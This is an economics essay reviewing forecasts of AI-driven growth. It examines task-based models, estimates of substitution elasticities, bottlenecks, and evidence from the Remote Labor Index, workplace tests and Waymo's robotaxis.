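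Jones and Tonetti treat the business calibration as one of two extremes and expect something in between. According to the Chinese translation of Jones's essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links. A note in the translation states that Jones went on leave from Stanford on June 30, 2026, to work as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

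### Cowen, Clancy and other sceptics of fast growth

Cowen reaches a similar forecast without a formal model. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. After forty years, that would make people about 22 percent richer than they would be without AI, a slightly larger gain than in the business calibration. He is optimistic about the technology itself, but much of the American economy consists of government and sectors it subsidises, such as universities, and he expects these to adopt AI slowly.

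Cowen also thinks that people will become the weak link in any team that includes AI. He argues that when a newer model works with people, much of its extra intelligence goes to waste because they can't tell how much better it is. This argument applies only while people remain in the process, as Cowen partly allows when he exempts specialised calculations that a machine can do alone.

His broadest argument is that growth has stayed close to 2 percent for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should be confident in a forecast far from that figure. This is a good reason for caution, but it also applies to forecasts that growth will stay near 2 percent. Someone who can't explain why growth has been stable can't be sure it will remain so when machines can do research.

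Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, made the historical argument more precise in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection*. In his simplified version of the model by Aghion and colleagues, inventing new technology requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Machines take over 1 percent of these tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of the workforce for the rest. But inventions get harder, so each task needs 1 percent more hours every year. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or covers every task.

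Clancy expects neither, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops and drug trials take time. Some jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice. Audiences want human performers, many professions require a licence, and in advertising or politics better AI on one side may cancel out better AI on the other. He doesn't think any one of these alone would prevent explosive growth. In sectors without bottlenecks, progress may be very fast, but the cost disease then shrinks their share of GDP.

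He and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as roughly 20 percent a year for at least a decade. He put the chance of it at 10 to 20 percent once AI is in use throughout the economy, while Besiroglu put it at about 65 percent if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks.

Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks matter less when digital workers are plentiful. He estimated that if AI did 75 percent of tasks, ten times as many digital workers would raise output as much as doubling all human inputs. But this holds only if σ is at least about 0.34. At Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, even an unlimited number of digital workers would raise output by only 81 percent if displaced workers didn't move to other tasks. His argument, like the one he made with Erdil, therefore depends mostly on whether those workers can move.

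He also argued, in line with the backloaded view, that severe bottlenecks would delay explosive growth without preventing it. Productivity would build up in the automated tasks without being fully used, then produce "very substantial sudden spurts in growth" once machines took over the final tasks. Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires full or accelerating automation, but differed mainly on how long that would take. Besiroglu expected AI to go from 20 percent of tasks to 90 percent within a few decades, because companies can buy computing power much faster than they can train engineers. Clancy pointed out that a 100-million-fold increase in the computing power used to train AI had not yet sped up growth.

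Some economists have since accepted that AI is improving explosively and still expect moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas called growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and gave 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That would be at least twice the historical rate. Slow-growth forecasts therefore range from Cowen's extra half a percentage point to a rate that the United States has not sustained in 150 years.

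### Objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complained that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that an economist could have built it ten years earlier from familiar parts. He praised it as a study of past growth but doubted that it would change the mind of anyone who expects AI to transform the economy.

One of Coey's objections is that the model has no separate stock of digital workers. Human labour grows slowly and holds back output, while a company can make as many copies of an AI that works like a software engineer as it can afford chips to run. He suggests adding digital workers to the model as a stock with its own investment.

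Adding digital workers to the model would change less than it seems to, because the model already has a stock of machines that grows with investment and can replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would add little, however many there were, if they could do only tasks that machines already do. They would make a large difference if they could do the tasks that currently limit output, but the automated share of tasks would then be rising faster than Jones and Tonetti assume.

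Coey's objection about feedback is stronger. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every machine, so a discovery that makes AI better at AI research counts the same as one that makes a better tractor. The model therefore can't represent AI that improves itself faster than the rest of the economy. It also doesn't let researchers focus on the tasks that limit output most.

In an experiment in the January version, Jones and Tonetti supposed that AI raised the productivity of research once, by 25 percent, a figure they called somewhat arbitrary. After 20 years, income was 22 percent above its old trend instead of 4 percent, or about one percentage point of extra growth a year. If so small a change can turn a barely noticeable effect into an obvious one, the slow result depends heavily on the assumption that AI does no more for research than earlier technologies did.

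Coey also doubts that numbers fitted to decades of past data will still hold. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If doubling the stock of ideas raised the research needed fourfold instead of eightfold, Φ in the March business calibration would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But with growth starting at 2 percent, the simplified formula still puts the explosion more than a century away. How quickly ideas get harder to find therefore matters greatly for the distant future, but the next few decades depend more on how fast machines are improving now.

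The computer calibration partly addresses this objection. It appeared in the March 29 version, 18 days after Coey's post, and assumes that machines improve far faster than they have across the economy as a whole. But it is still based on historical data from one industry.

Finally, Coey suggests that AI may make people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, people and machines never work on a task together, and people improve by 0.5 percent a year. If AI raised this to 1.5 percent, productivity growth would immediately rise by nearly 0.6 percentage points, since labour earns 58 percent of income. That is more than the entire effect Cowen expects from AI. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

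Bayesian Investor, the blog that treats energy rather than labour as the main limit after 2030, accepts much of the model but expects much faster automation. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. It attributes nearly all of this gap to disagreement about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this by about 2030 and thinks the slow calibration implies the 2040s or later.

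The post argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. As evidence of a faster trend, the author cites a graph by the research group METR that shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. The author expects the same pattern in physical work. On this view, robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and ordinary engineering can solve the remaining hardware problems.

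The forecast requires automation to proceed much faster than it has in the past. If firms had until 2035 to install the robots, and people then did only 1 percent of tasks, the automation rate on Jones and Tonetti's measure would have to average about 25 percent a year from 2023. That is almost six times the rate in the computer industry and fourteen times the rate in private business.

Jones uses self-driving cars to show how slowly automation can proceed. Robotic cars first completed a long desert course in 2005, in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. The post's author could reply that those cars were built for a single task, whereas a robot that can learn many kinds of tasks would not need another 20 years for each new job. The history of driving would then be a poor guide to the next tasks, but only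 if physical skills transfer between jobs as readily as the author assumes.

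## How strongly tasks depend on one another, and whether firms can work around the gaps

Small differences in σ lead to very different forecasts. When infinitely productive machines do nine tenths of all tasks, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the gain from 27-fold to 100-fold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and from 2.7-fold to tenfold if they don't. Forecasters who expect the last human tasks to hold back growth usually assume values near the low end. Those who expect visible growth reply that firms and their customers will find ways around whatever machines can't do.

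### Estimates from wages and machines

Economists rarely observe tasks directly, so most of the evidence on σ comes from how firms substitute between capital and labour. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more machines per worker, and the capital-labour elasticity measures how many more.

Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimated this elasticity, σ, at about 0.5, using data on 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021. Capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose 0.9 percentage points a year faster than the cost of capital. These growth rates fit more than one value of σ. If technology favoured neither input, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9, but it could also be 0.5 if labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. To choose between such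 explanations, Young assumed that unexpected changes in the productivity of one input are unrelated to those in the others. He calls this assumption "heroic", though he checked how far his results depend on it.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, instead compared American factories in places where wages differ for reasons unrelated to factory technology, such as a climate that attracts workers. They estimated that the elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.5 within a single plant. Their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, between 0.5 and 0.7, because customers also shift between plants.

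Literature reviews leave similar room for disagreement. Young describes one by Gechert and colleagues that covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three quarters of the estimates are below 1, and he reports a corrected figure of about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti cite the same review for a mean of 0.3.

Some estimates are much higher. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian used data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and separated computing equipment and intellectual property (the group AI belongs to) from traditional capital. The paper found that this group substitutes for labour with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements labour.

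### Why tasks are different from capital and labour

When wages rise, a farm can run its existing tractors for longer, or it can buy a harvester to do work people used to do. Estimates of capital-labour substitution include both responses, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) covers only the first, because buying the harvester moves a whole task from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital-labour elasticity as an upper limit on σ, and use this to justify setting σ to 0.3.

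The argument supports a low σ but not 0.3 in particular, since 0.1 would also fit under a limit of 0.5. An elasticity above 1, such as Jerbashian's for computing, is also compatible with a low σ if computers were taking over new tasks at the time, but a limit that high barely constrains σ.

For the same reason, we can infer little about σ from evidence that AI easily replaces people in a particular task. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that firms are replacing paid labour with AI at 4–5% of the cost, but warns that this does not show what will happen to labour in the economy as a whole.

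In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a more direct figure for tasks within an occupation, an elasticity of 0.49 estimated by the economist Anders Humlum in 2021. They also collect elasticities for larger units, such as occupations and industries. For the inputs firms buy from one another, *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) cites a study of the 2011 Japanese earthquake, which suddenly cut off many firms' suppliers.

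| What substitutes for what | Elasticity | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti's assumption |
| Tasks within an occupation | 0.49 | Humlum's estimate |
| Capital and labour within a factory | 0.3 to 0.5 | Local wage differences |
| Capital and labour in all manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | The same, plus shifts between factories |
| Inputs from different suppliers | 1.2 | The Japanese earthquake |
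| Occupations | 1.57 | Midpoint of two earlier estimates |
| Industries within a broad sector | 2.98 | Earlier estimate |
| Broad sectors | 1.01 | Earlier estimate |

Substitution is generally harder inside a production process than between finished products. A model with a single σ can represent only one of these levels, so a value that fits the tasks in one job well may be too low for the whole economy.

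There is still too little data on AI development itself to help. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used only 27 observations to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute between computing power and researchers' work. One version of the model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means substitution is very easy. Another gave −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, the value that means no substitution.

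### Computing's share of income

With σ below 1, computing should take a smaller share of income as it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

The fall in computers' share is good evidence that σ is below 1. Computers kept taking over new tasks after 2000, which alone would have raised their share, and if σ were above 1, falling prices would have raised it further. Complementarity is the simplest explanation for the fall.

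The figures are much less useful for choosing a value of σ below 1. If computers had kept doing the same tasks and σ were 0.3, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would have cut their share from 4.3 to 0.9 percent. The cost of a calculation has fallen far more than tenfold since 2000, but the share has dropped by less than a third. Either σ is closer to 1 for computing, or new uses for computers offset most of the fall in their share.

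### How rigid firms can add up to a flexible economy

In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can be flexible even if none of its firms are. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises his result as showing that firms with an elasticity of 0 can together behave like an economy with an elasticity of 1.

Suppose people can supply 100 hours of work a day, and three kinds of firm make the same product. The first kind needs 4 hours of human work and 1 hour of machine time per unit, the second needs 2 hours of each, and the third needs 1 hour of human work and 4 hours of machine time. No firm can change the amounts it needs per unit, but workers and machines can move to whichever kind of firm makes the best use of them.

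| Machine hours available | Recipe of the firms that produce | Units made |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 human hours, 1 machine hour | 25 |
| 100 | 2 human hours, 2 machine hours | 50 |
| 400 | 1 human hour, 4 machine hours | 100 |
| 1,600 | 1 human hour, 4 machine hours | 100 |

In the first three rows, each fourfold increase in machine time doubles output, as in a Cobb-Douglas economy that gives people and machines equal weight. If only the middle kind of firm existed, output would never pass 50. Even with every kind of firm, output stops rising at 400 machine hours, because the most automated firms still need an hour of human work per unit. Output can rise further only if someone finds a recipe that needs less human work.

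Houthakker assumed a particular pattern of differences among firms, in which their efficiency at using each input follows a Pareto distribution, with a few firms far ahead of the rest. As Oberfield and Raval note, economists have known since work by David Levhari in 1968 that other patterns give other elasticities. They therefore measured how much factories really differ. In the simplest version of their model, the elasticity for the whole economy is

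(1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity within each plant, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly customers respond to prices. χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labour, from 0 if they all have the same mix to 1 if each uses only capital or only labour.

If two plants have equal costs, and one spends 20 percent on capital while the other spends 40 percent, χ is about 0.05. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 4, the total elasticity is 0.57, a third of which comes from customers moving between the plants. This is close to what Oberfield and Raval found for American manufacturing. If both plants were completely rigid, the total would be only 0.19. Differences among existing factories therefore add some flexibility, but far less than in Houthakker's case. New firms built around AI could differ much more from existing ones, which would raise χ.

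Demirer and colleagues apply Houthakker's idea to AI. Every firm in their model has a rigid process and access to the same AI, but the AI works better in some firms than in others. With the right spread in how well it works, the whole economy has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between manual work, the work of managing AI, and capital. They assume that σ is below 1 and calculate the spread that would produce it. This proves that rigid firms can add up to such an economy, but they don't estimate σ.

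### Abrupt firms and smooth totals

Individual firms may still change abruptly when AI quality crosses a threshold. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a firm with two specialists reaches a point where one less-skilled worker can supervise both steps as a chain. The firm's labour cost falls only from 18 to about 12.5 before that point, then drops to 2 as the AI improves further.

Whether the whole economy also changes abruptly depends on how many firms reach such a point at once. Suppose 1,000 equal firms each double their output on the day they reorganise. If those days are spread evenly over 20 years, total output grows by 5 percent in the first year and 2.6 percent in the last. But if every firm is waiting for the same thing, such as a robot hand that can handle soft objects or a change in liability law, total output doubles as soon as it arrives.

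The aggregation result doesn't determine which of these will happen. Demirer and colleagues assume that all firms expect the same quality of AI and therefore organise work the same way, so they would all reorganise at the same time as AI improved. Growth would be smooth only if firms reorganised at different levels of AI quality. That seems likely when their processes differ, but much less likely when they all lack the same ability.

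### Ways around a bottleneck

*AI and jobs* criticises models that treat substitution as a fixed technical fact, when it also depends on how firms organise work. Bayesian Investor similarly points out that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti do allow for new ways of doing a task. For example, farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors. In the model, each change makes tilling more productive, but tilling always remains one of the tasks.

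Real firms can also remove a task. Many farmers, for example, no longer till and instead drill seed into unploughed ground. If human work is the only remaining limit on output, a redesign that halves the human work needed per unit doubles output, and one that eliminates human work removes the limit. Jones and Tonetti's model can represent the first kind of redesign but not the second, so it may make bottlenecks look more permanent than they are.

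New firms may find this easier than old ones because they have no staff or buildings to reorganise. In the past, however, new entrants seem to have added little to the substitution between capital and labour. Oberfield and Raval calculated the elasticity for manufacturing with and without the entry and exit of plants, and found a fairly small difference. When they also allowed for the invention of new technologies, the elasticity rose but stayed below 1. These results come from ordinary differences in wages, though, and a twentyfold cost advantage might attract entirely new kinds of firms.

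Customers can avoid a bottleneck by buying something else. Suppose households spend half their budget on a product that machines make entirely and half on one that needs human workers, and the price of the automated product then falls by 90%.

| Elasticity between the two products | How much further the budget goes | Share of spending on the automated product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 17% |
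| 1.01, as between broad sectors | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 2.98, as between industries within a sector | 7.1 times | 99% |

If the two products are close substitutes, such as rail and air travel on the same route, customers nearly abandon the one that needs people, so its bottleneck hardly matters. The bottleneck still limits the gain when the products belong to different sectors, because very cheap films, for example, can't replace a hip operation.

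### Work that can stay scarce

An economy can sometimes grow without expanding a particular task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit does too. All other work is supplementary, meaning output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

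Restrepo suggests that growing food, producing energy, advancing science, delivering goods and keeping a country secure may be bottlenecks, while literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics may be supplementary. He offers these only as illustrations, and some are debatable. For instance, a shortage of judges could limit the energy supply by prolonging a planning dispute over a power station.

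He then proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. The proof assumes that enough computing power can reproduce anything people do, and that its supply grows without limit. Suppose reproducing an hour of some human work takes $10,000 of computing. Firms have no reason to automate that work as long as people charge less. If the work is a bottleneck, economic growth raises its price until automating it is cheaper. The price of supplementary work may never get that high, so people can keep doing it without slowing growth.

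The production function with constant elasticity leaves out this second possibility. At any finite σ, the value of an extra unit of a fixed task rises without limit as output grows, so every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. This matters for one of Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases, in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks and growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year. That slowdown requires the 3 percent to include bottlenecks that machines can never take over, so it need not happen if people keep only hospitality and the arts. However, Restrepo's result concerns the very long run and gives no dates.

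### Bank tellers and cash machines

American bank tellers show how people can keep part of a job for decades until customers no longer need it. Gans mentions tellers as a case in which firms reorganised work while demand grew. According to David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

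Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, partly because branches became cheaper to run and partly because deregulation made them easier to open. A one-third fall in tellers per branch and a 40 percent rise in branches would leave 93 percent of the original jobs. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time advising customers and selling them other services.

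Since 2010 the number of bank tellers has fallen by more than a quarter, as customers have moved to banking by computer and phone. Many customers stopped coming to the counter, so banks didn't need a machine that could do everything a teller does. This supports the view that businesses can get around a bottleneck without automating every task in the old process. But the change took decades and depended on separate inventions, so it is weak evidence that businesses can do this quickly.

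### How much work has to stay human

Forecasts also depend on the share of work that people must keep doing, since Amdahl's law limits the gain to one divided by that share. The share is even less certain than σ, and nobody seems to have measured how small it could get for knowledge work. The available studies instead record how people currently spend their time.

In one such study, published in 2016, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27 percent of their day face to face with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. If all the face-to-face time were necessary and everything else could be automated, AI could make a physician at most 3.7 times as productive. But the observers did not ask how much of the face-to-face time patients needed. If half of it were merely customary, the limit would double to 7.4.

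A forecast can also overstate the gains from automation if it counts time saved on paperwork that serves no purpose, since a clinic could drop that paperwork without AI. Automation can still save time where the law requires a human. A radiologist may have to sign every report, but signing takes only seconds if a machine has reliably read the scan.

Researchers could get closer to the minimum human share of the work with methods economists have used since the 1970s to compare the efficiency of hospitals and bank branches. They could look for the clinics that resolve each case with the least human time, rather than timing an average physician, and repeat the comparison as AI tools spread. That would show the lowest human share achieved so far, although a better process might need even less.

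## Whether the last human tasks are automated together or one at a time

The relation between output and the automated share of tasks does not involve time. At σ = 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold as machines go from doing 90 percent of tasks to doing 95 percent, provided displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The economy grows by 169 percent if that step takes one year, but by an average of 2 percent a year if it takes fifty, which is too slow to count as a takeoff.

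### From the automated share to growth

Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, so h = 1 − β. With infinitely productive machines and workers who move, output is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). Taking logarithms gives

log Y = −log h / (1 − σ)

Over a short period, the change in the logarithm of a quantity is its growth rate, so

growth of output = (rate at which h shrinks) / (1 − σ)

The rate is a percentage of h, the share of tasks people still do. When people do half of all tasks, automating one more percentage point of tasks shrinks h by 2 percent. When they do only 5 percent, it shrinks h by 20 percent. At σ = 0.3, output doubles each time h falls by 38 percent, whatever the starting level of h. Under Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if h falls by that much over a four-year period before it first does so within a single year. If workers can't move between tasks, growth is only σ times as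 large.

The table compares two paths on which machines do half of all tasks after ten years. On the first, the automated share rises by five percentage points a year. On the second, the human share halves every ten years. In both cases σ is 0.3 and workers move.

| Year | Automated share, straight line | Growth that year | Automated share, steady halving | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
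| 1 | 5% | 7.6% | 7% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 50% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 75% | 30% | 65% | 10.4% |
| 18 | 90% | 78% | 71% | 10.4% |
| 19 | 95% | 169% | 73% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 100% | No limit | 75% | 10.4% |

On the second path, machines do 90 percent of tasks after 33 years and 99 percent after 66, and growth is still 10.4 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in the past, 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year. At that pace, the share of tasks left to humans halves about every 41 years.

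In this model, growth becomes unbounded on any path where the human share reaches zero on a definite date, because the share must halve infinitely many times before then. If people always keep some tasks, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's three long-run cases, automation eventually stops adding to growth.

### How the difficulty of tasks sets the path

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how the last human tasks could be automated either together or one at a time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) They break work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises by a constant percentage a year, in line with Moore's law.

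The path of automation depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. If difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, in which some tasks are far harder than the rest, each doubling of computing power lets machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If each doubling instead brings the same number of tasks within reach, up to some maximum difficulty, the automated share rises in a straight line to 100 percent. Korinek and Suh think there may be a maximum because the brain's computing power is finite. People might also keep some tasks if society doesn't want machines to replace priests, judges or lawmakers.

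In their steady scenario, the human share shrinks by 1 percent a year and σ is 0.5. The formula gives growth of 2 percent, about the same as their simulation. In two other scenarios, full automation arrives after 20 years and after 5 years, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Growth then climbs to about 18 percent a year and stays there.

Growth doesn't explode in these scenarios because machines are no more productive than people at any task, and the economy has a limited stock of them. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, automating every task at once would raise output by only 31 percent. After that, growth is limited by how fast the economy can build more machines. At 18 percent a year, compounded continuously, output doubles in just under four years and never within one, so even full automation within five years counts as a slow takeoff.

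The 18 percent depends on the assumptions in Korinek and Suh's simulations, so it is not a forecast. They hold technology constant and assume that capital produces half its own value in output each year. If capital were about three times as productive, output could double within a year.

### General systems and aimed innovation

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give the electronic calculator as an example of a machine that did only one kind of task. It replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the work they retrained for. By contrast, they argue, an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and so could take over new jobs as they appeared. AI might then soon automate the tasks that displaced workers move to.

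Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks, which also suggests that many jobs could change together. An economics lecturer plans a course, prepares slides, reads students' faces and grades problem sets, and other jobs involve many of the same tasks. A machine that learned to read faces well would remove an obstacle to automating teaching, nursing and sales at the same time.

Recent models have improved at many things at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 73 percent on reading charts, up from 45 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Its score rose from 31 to 51 percent on business workflows and from 28 to 65 percent on controlling robots in simulation. If abilities rise together, the last human tasks could become automatable together, though the simulated robot tests don't include physical problems such as worn parts or wet floors.

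Another reason to expect the last tasks to be automated quickly is economic. Coey argues that companies will have strong incentives to aim innovation at whatever limits output. The production function gives an idea of how strong those incentives would be. At σ = 0.3, with workers who move between tasks, automating one more percentage point of all tasks raises output by 3 percent when people do half of them and by 16 percent when they do a tenth. Output is also ten times as high in the second case, so the absolute gain is about 55 times as large.

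An inventor would capture only part of that gain, and the last tasks may remain because they are the hardest to automate. Money can pay for more research, data and computing power, but it helps less where the obstacle is a law, a customer's preference for a person or a trial that takes two years. Innovation aimed at the last tasks should therefore speed up automation more for those that are technically difficult than for those that people keep for other reasons.

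### Data and the cost of small uses

Machines may also run short of the data they need to learn the remaining tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. Their productivity in the task is proportional to the stock of data raised to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1. At η = 0.2, doubling the data makes machines 15 percent more productive.

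Automation is fast at first, with the automated share rising in nearly a straight line, because machines start with a large stock of data. In the numerical example of Farboodi and colleagues, it slows noticeably at about 95 percent. In the long run, the human share falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so each halving of the human share takes the economy to a date sixteen times as far from the start. If people did 10 percent of tasks after 20 years of this slow phase, they would still do 5 percent after 320. At η = 0.5, the share would fall to 5 percent after 40 years. The length of the tail therefore depends heavily on η, and 0.2 is a value chosen for illustration.

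This result also assumes a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy save and build more machines, output grows explosively, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data helps very little. So the slow tail in their fixed-stock result is weak evidence for slow growth in an economy that is investing heavily in chips and data centres.

However, the model qualifies Coey's argument. When tasks are complements, firms use relatively more of their machinery on tasks with little data, which produces more data about them. But firms don't take into account how much that data will later help everyone else. Farboodi and colleagues find that the economy would do better if firms put even more machinery into these bottleneck tasks early on.

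The cost of adapting AI to small uses leaves another tail of unautomated tasks, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates for computer vision. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than a suitable system costs. Across the American economy, the researchers judged 80 percent of vision tasks technically feasible to automate, but only 23 percent, measured by pay, were also worth automating. Automating the last 15 percent of vision tasks would not be worthwhile even for a firm with more than a million workers.

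The researchers also found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. If costs fall by a constant percentage each year, the share rises linearly and growth eventually becomes explosive, so the need for exponential cost declines doesn't by itself imply slow growth. Growth stays moderate only if the share starts to rise more slowly, as it may for the last 15 percent.

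The 23 percent figure is probably out of date, because it assumes that each firm pays to train a system for its own use. Brookings puts the figure at up to 88 percent if suppliers serve whole industries at competitive prices, and a general model that can examine a photograph on request needs even less adapting. Still, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

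Legal duties can keep people in a process long after machines could replace them. These last human tasks can end abruptly when the law changes, though less abruptly if states and professions change their rules in different years.

### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index measures full automation more directly than most tests of AI. It consists of 240 projects, mostly past jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI gets no credit for a project they reject, even if it did nine tenths of the work well.

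In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 then reached 41.3 percent, more than twice Fable 5.1's 17.9 percent. Fable 5.2 was released on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

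Over those 13 months, the share of projects that AI could not complete fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, a drop of 40 percent. If the human share of all tasks in the economy fell that fast, output would double in about a year at σ = 0.3 with workers who move. AI can therefore become able to complete whole pieces of work very quickly. As in O-ring production, though, scores on whole projects can jump even when each step improves only moderately.

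The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that take professionals longer. In mid-2026, models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a real-time game. If a few missing abilities like these hold back many projects, a single advance could let models complete many of them at once.

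Part of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better test conditions. Newer models had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised the work. Running Fable 5 could cost up to the spending limit of $150 per project, and a client who spent that much every time would have paid about $950 for each acceptable result.

People also still had to check the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on two new models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as the human evaluators did. Human checking was quick, averaging 11 minutes in the original study, but the evaluators could compare the work with the professional's version, which a real client would not have.

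The index is no guide to how the last human tasks in the rest of the economy will be automated. It leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client, and it covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A few scores also aren't enough to tell whether progress will continue to 100 percent or flatten at 80.

Tests on regular employees' work suggest that a gap remains there too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

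### Driverless cars

Driving shows how long the last part of a process can take to automate. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

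Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred these cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average, but rare situations still keep them off some roads, partly because there is so little data on those situations. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up only about three times in the 270 million miles Waymo's cars had driven. Engineers can simulate such situations, but only the ones they think of.

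However, Waymo could sell city rides before it had automated freeway driving. A process with a long tail of difficult cases can still produce value early if the company can separate the easy cases from the hard ones. This weakens the case for backloaded value, since some trips were fully automated years before others.

The record provides little evidence about economic growth. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01 percent of that. Along with the missing abilities, the cost of cars and the need to prepare each city have probably slowed Waymo's expansion.

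The two records differ partly because mistakes do more harm in some work than in others. A client can reject a bad logo and lose only a few minutes, so an AI that succeeds 41 percent of the time is already useful. On a freeway, even one failure in a million could kill someone. Fast automation is therefore most likely in computer work that people can check easily, and a long tail of unautomated tasks is most likely in physical work and wherever someone is legally responsible for the result. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 almost an AGI for intellectual work on a computer, but notes that such work is only one task among many in most jobs.

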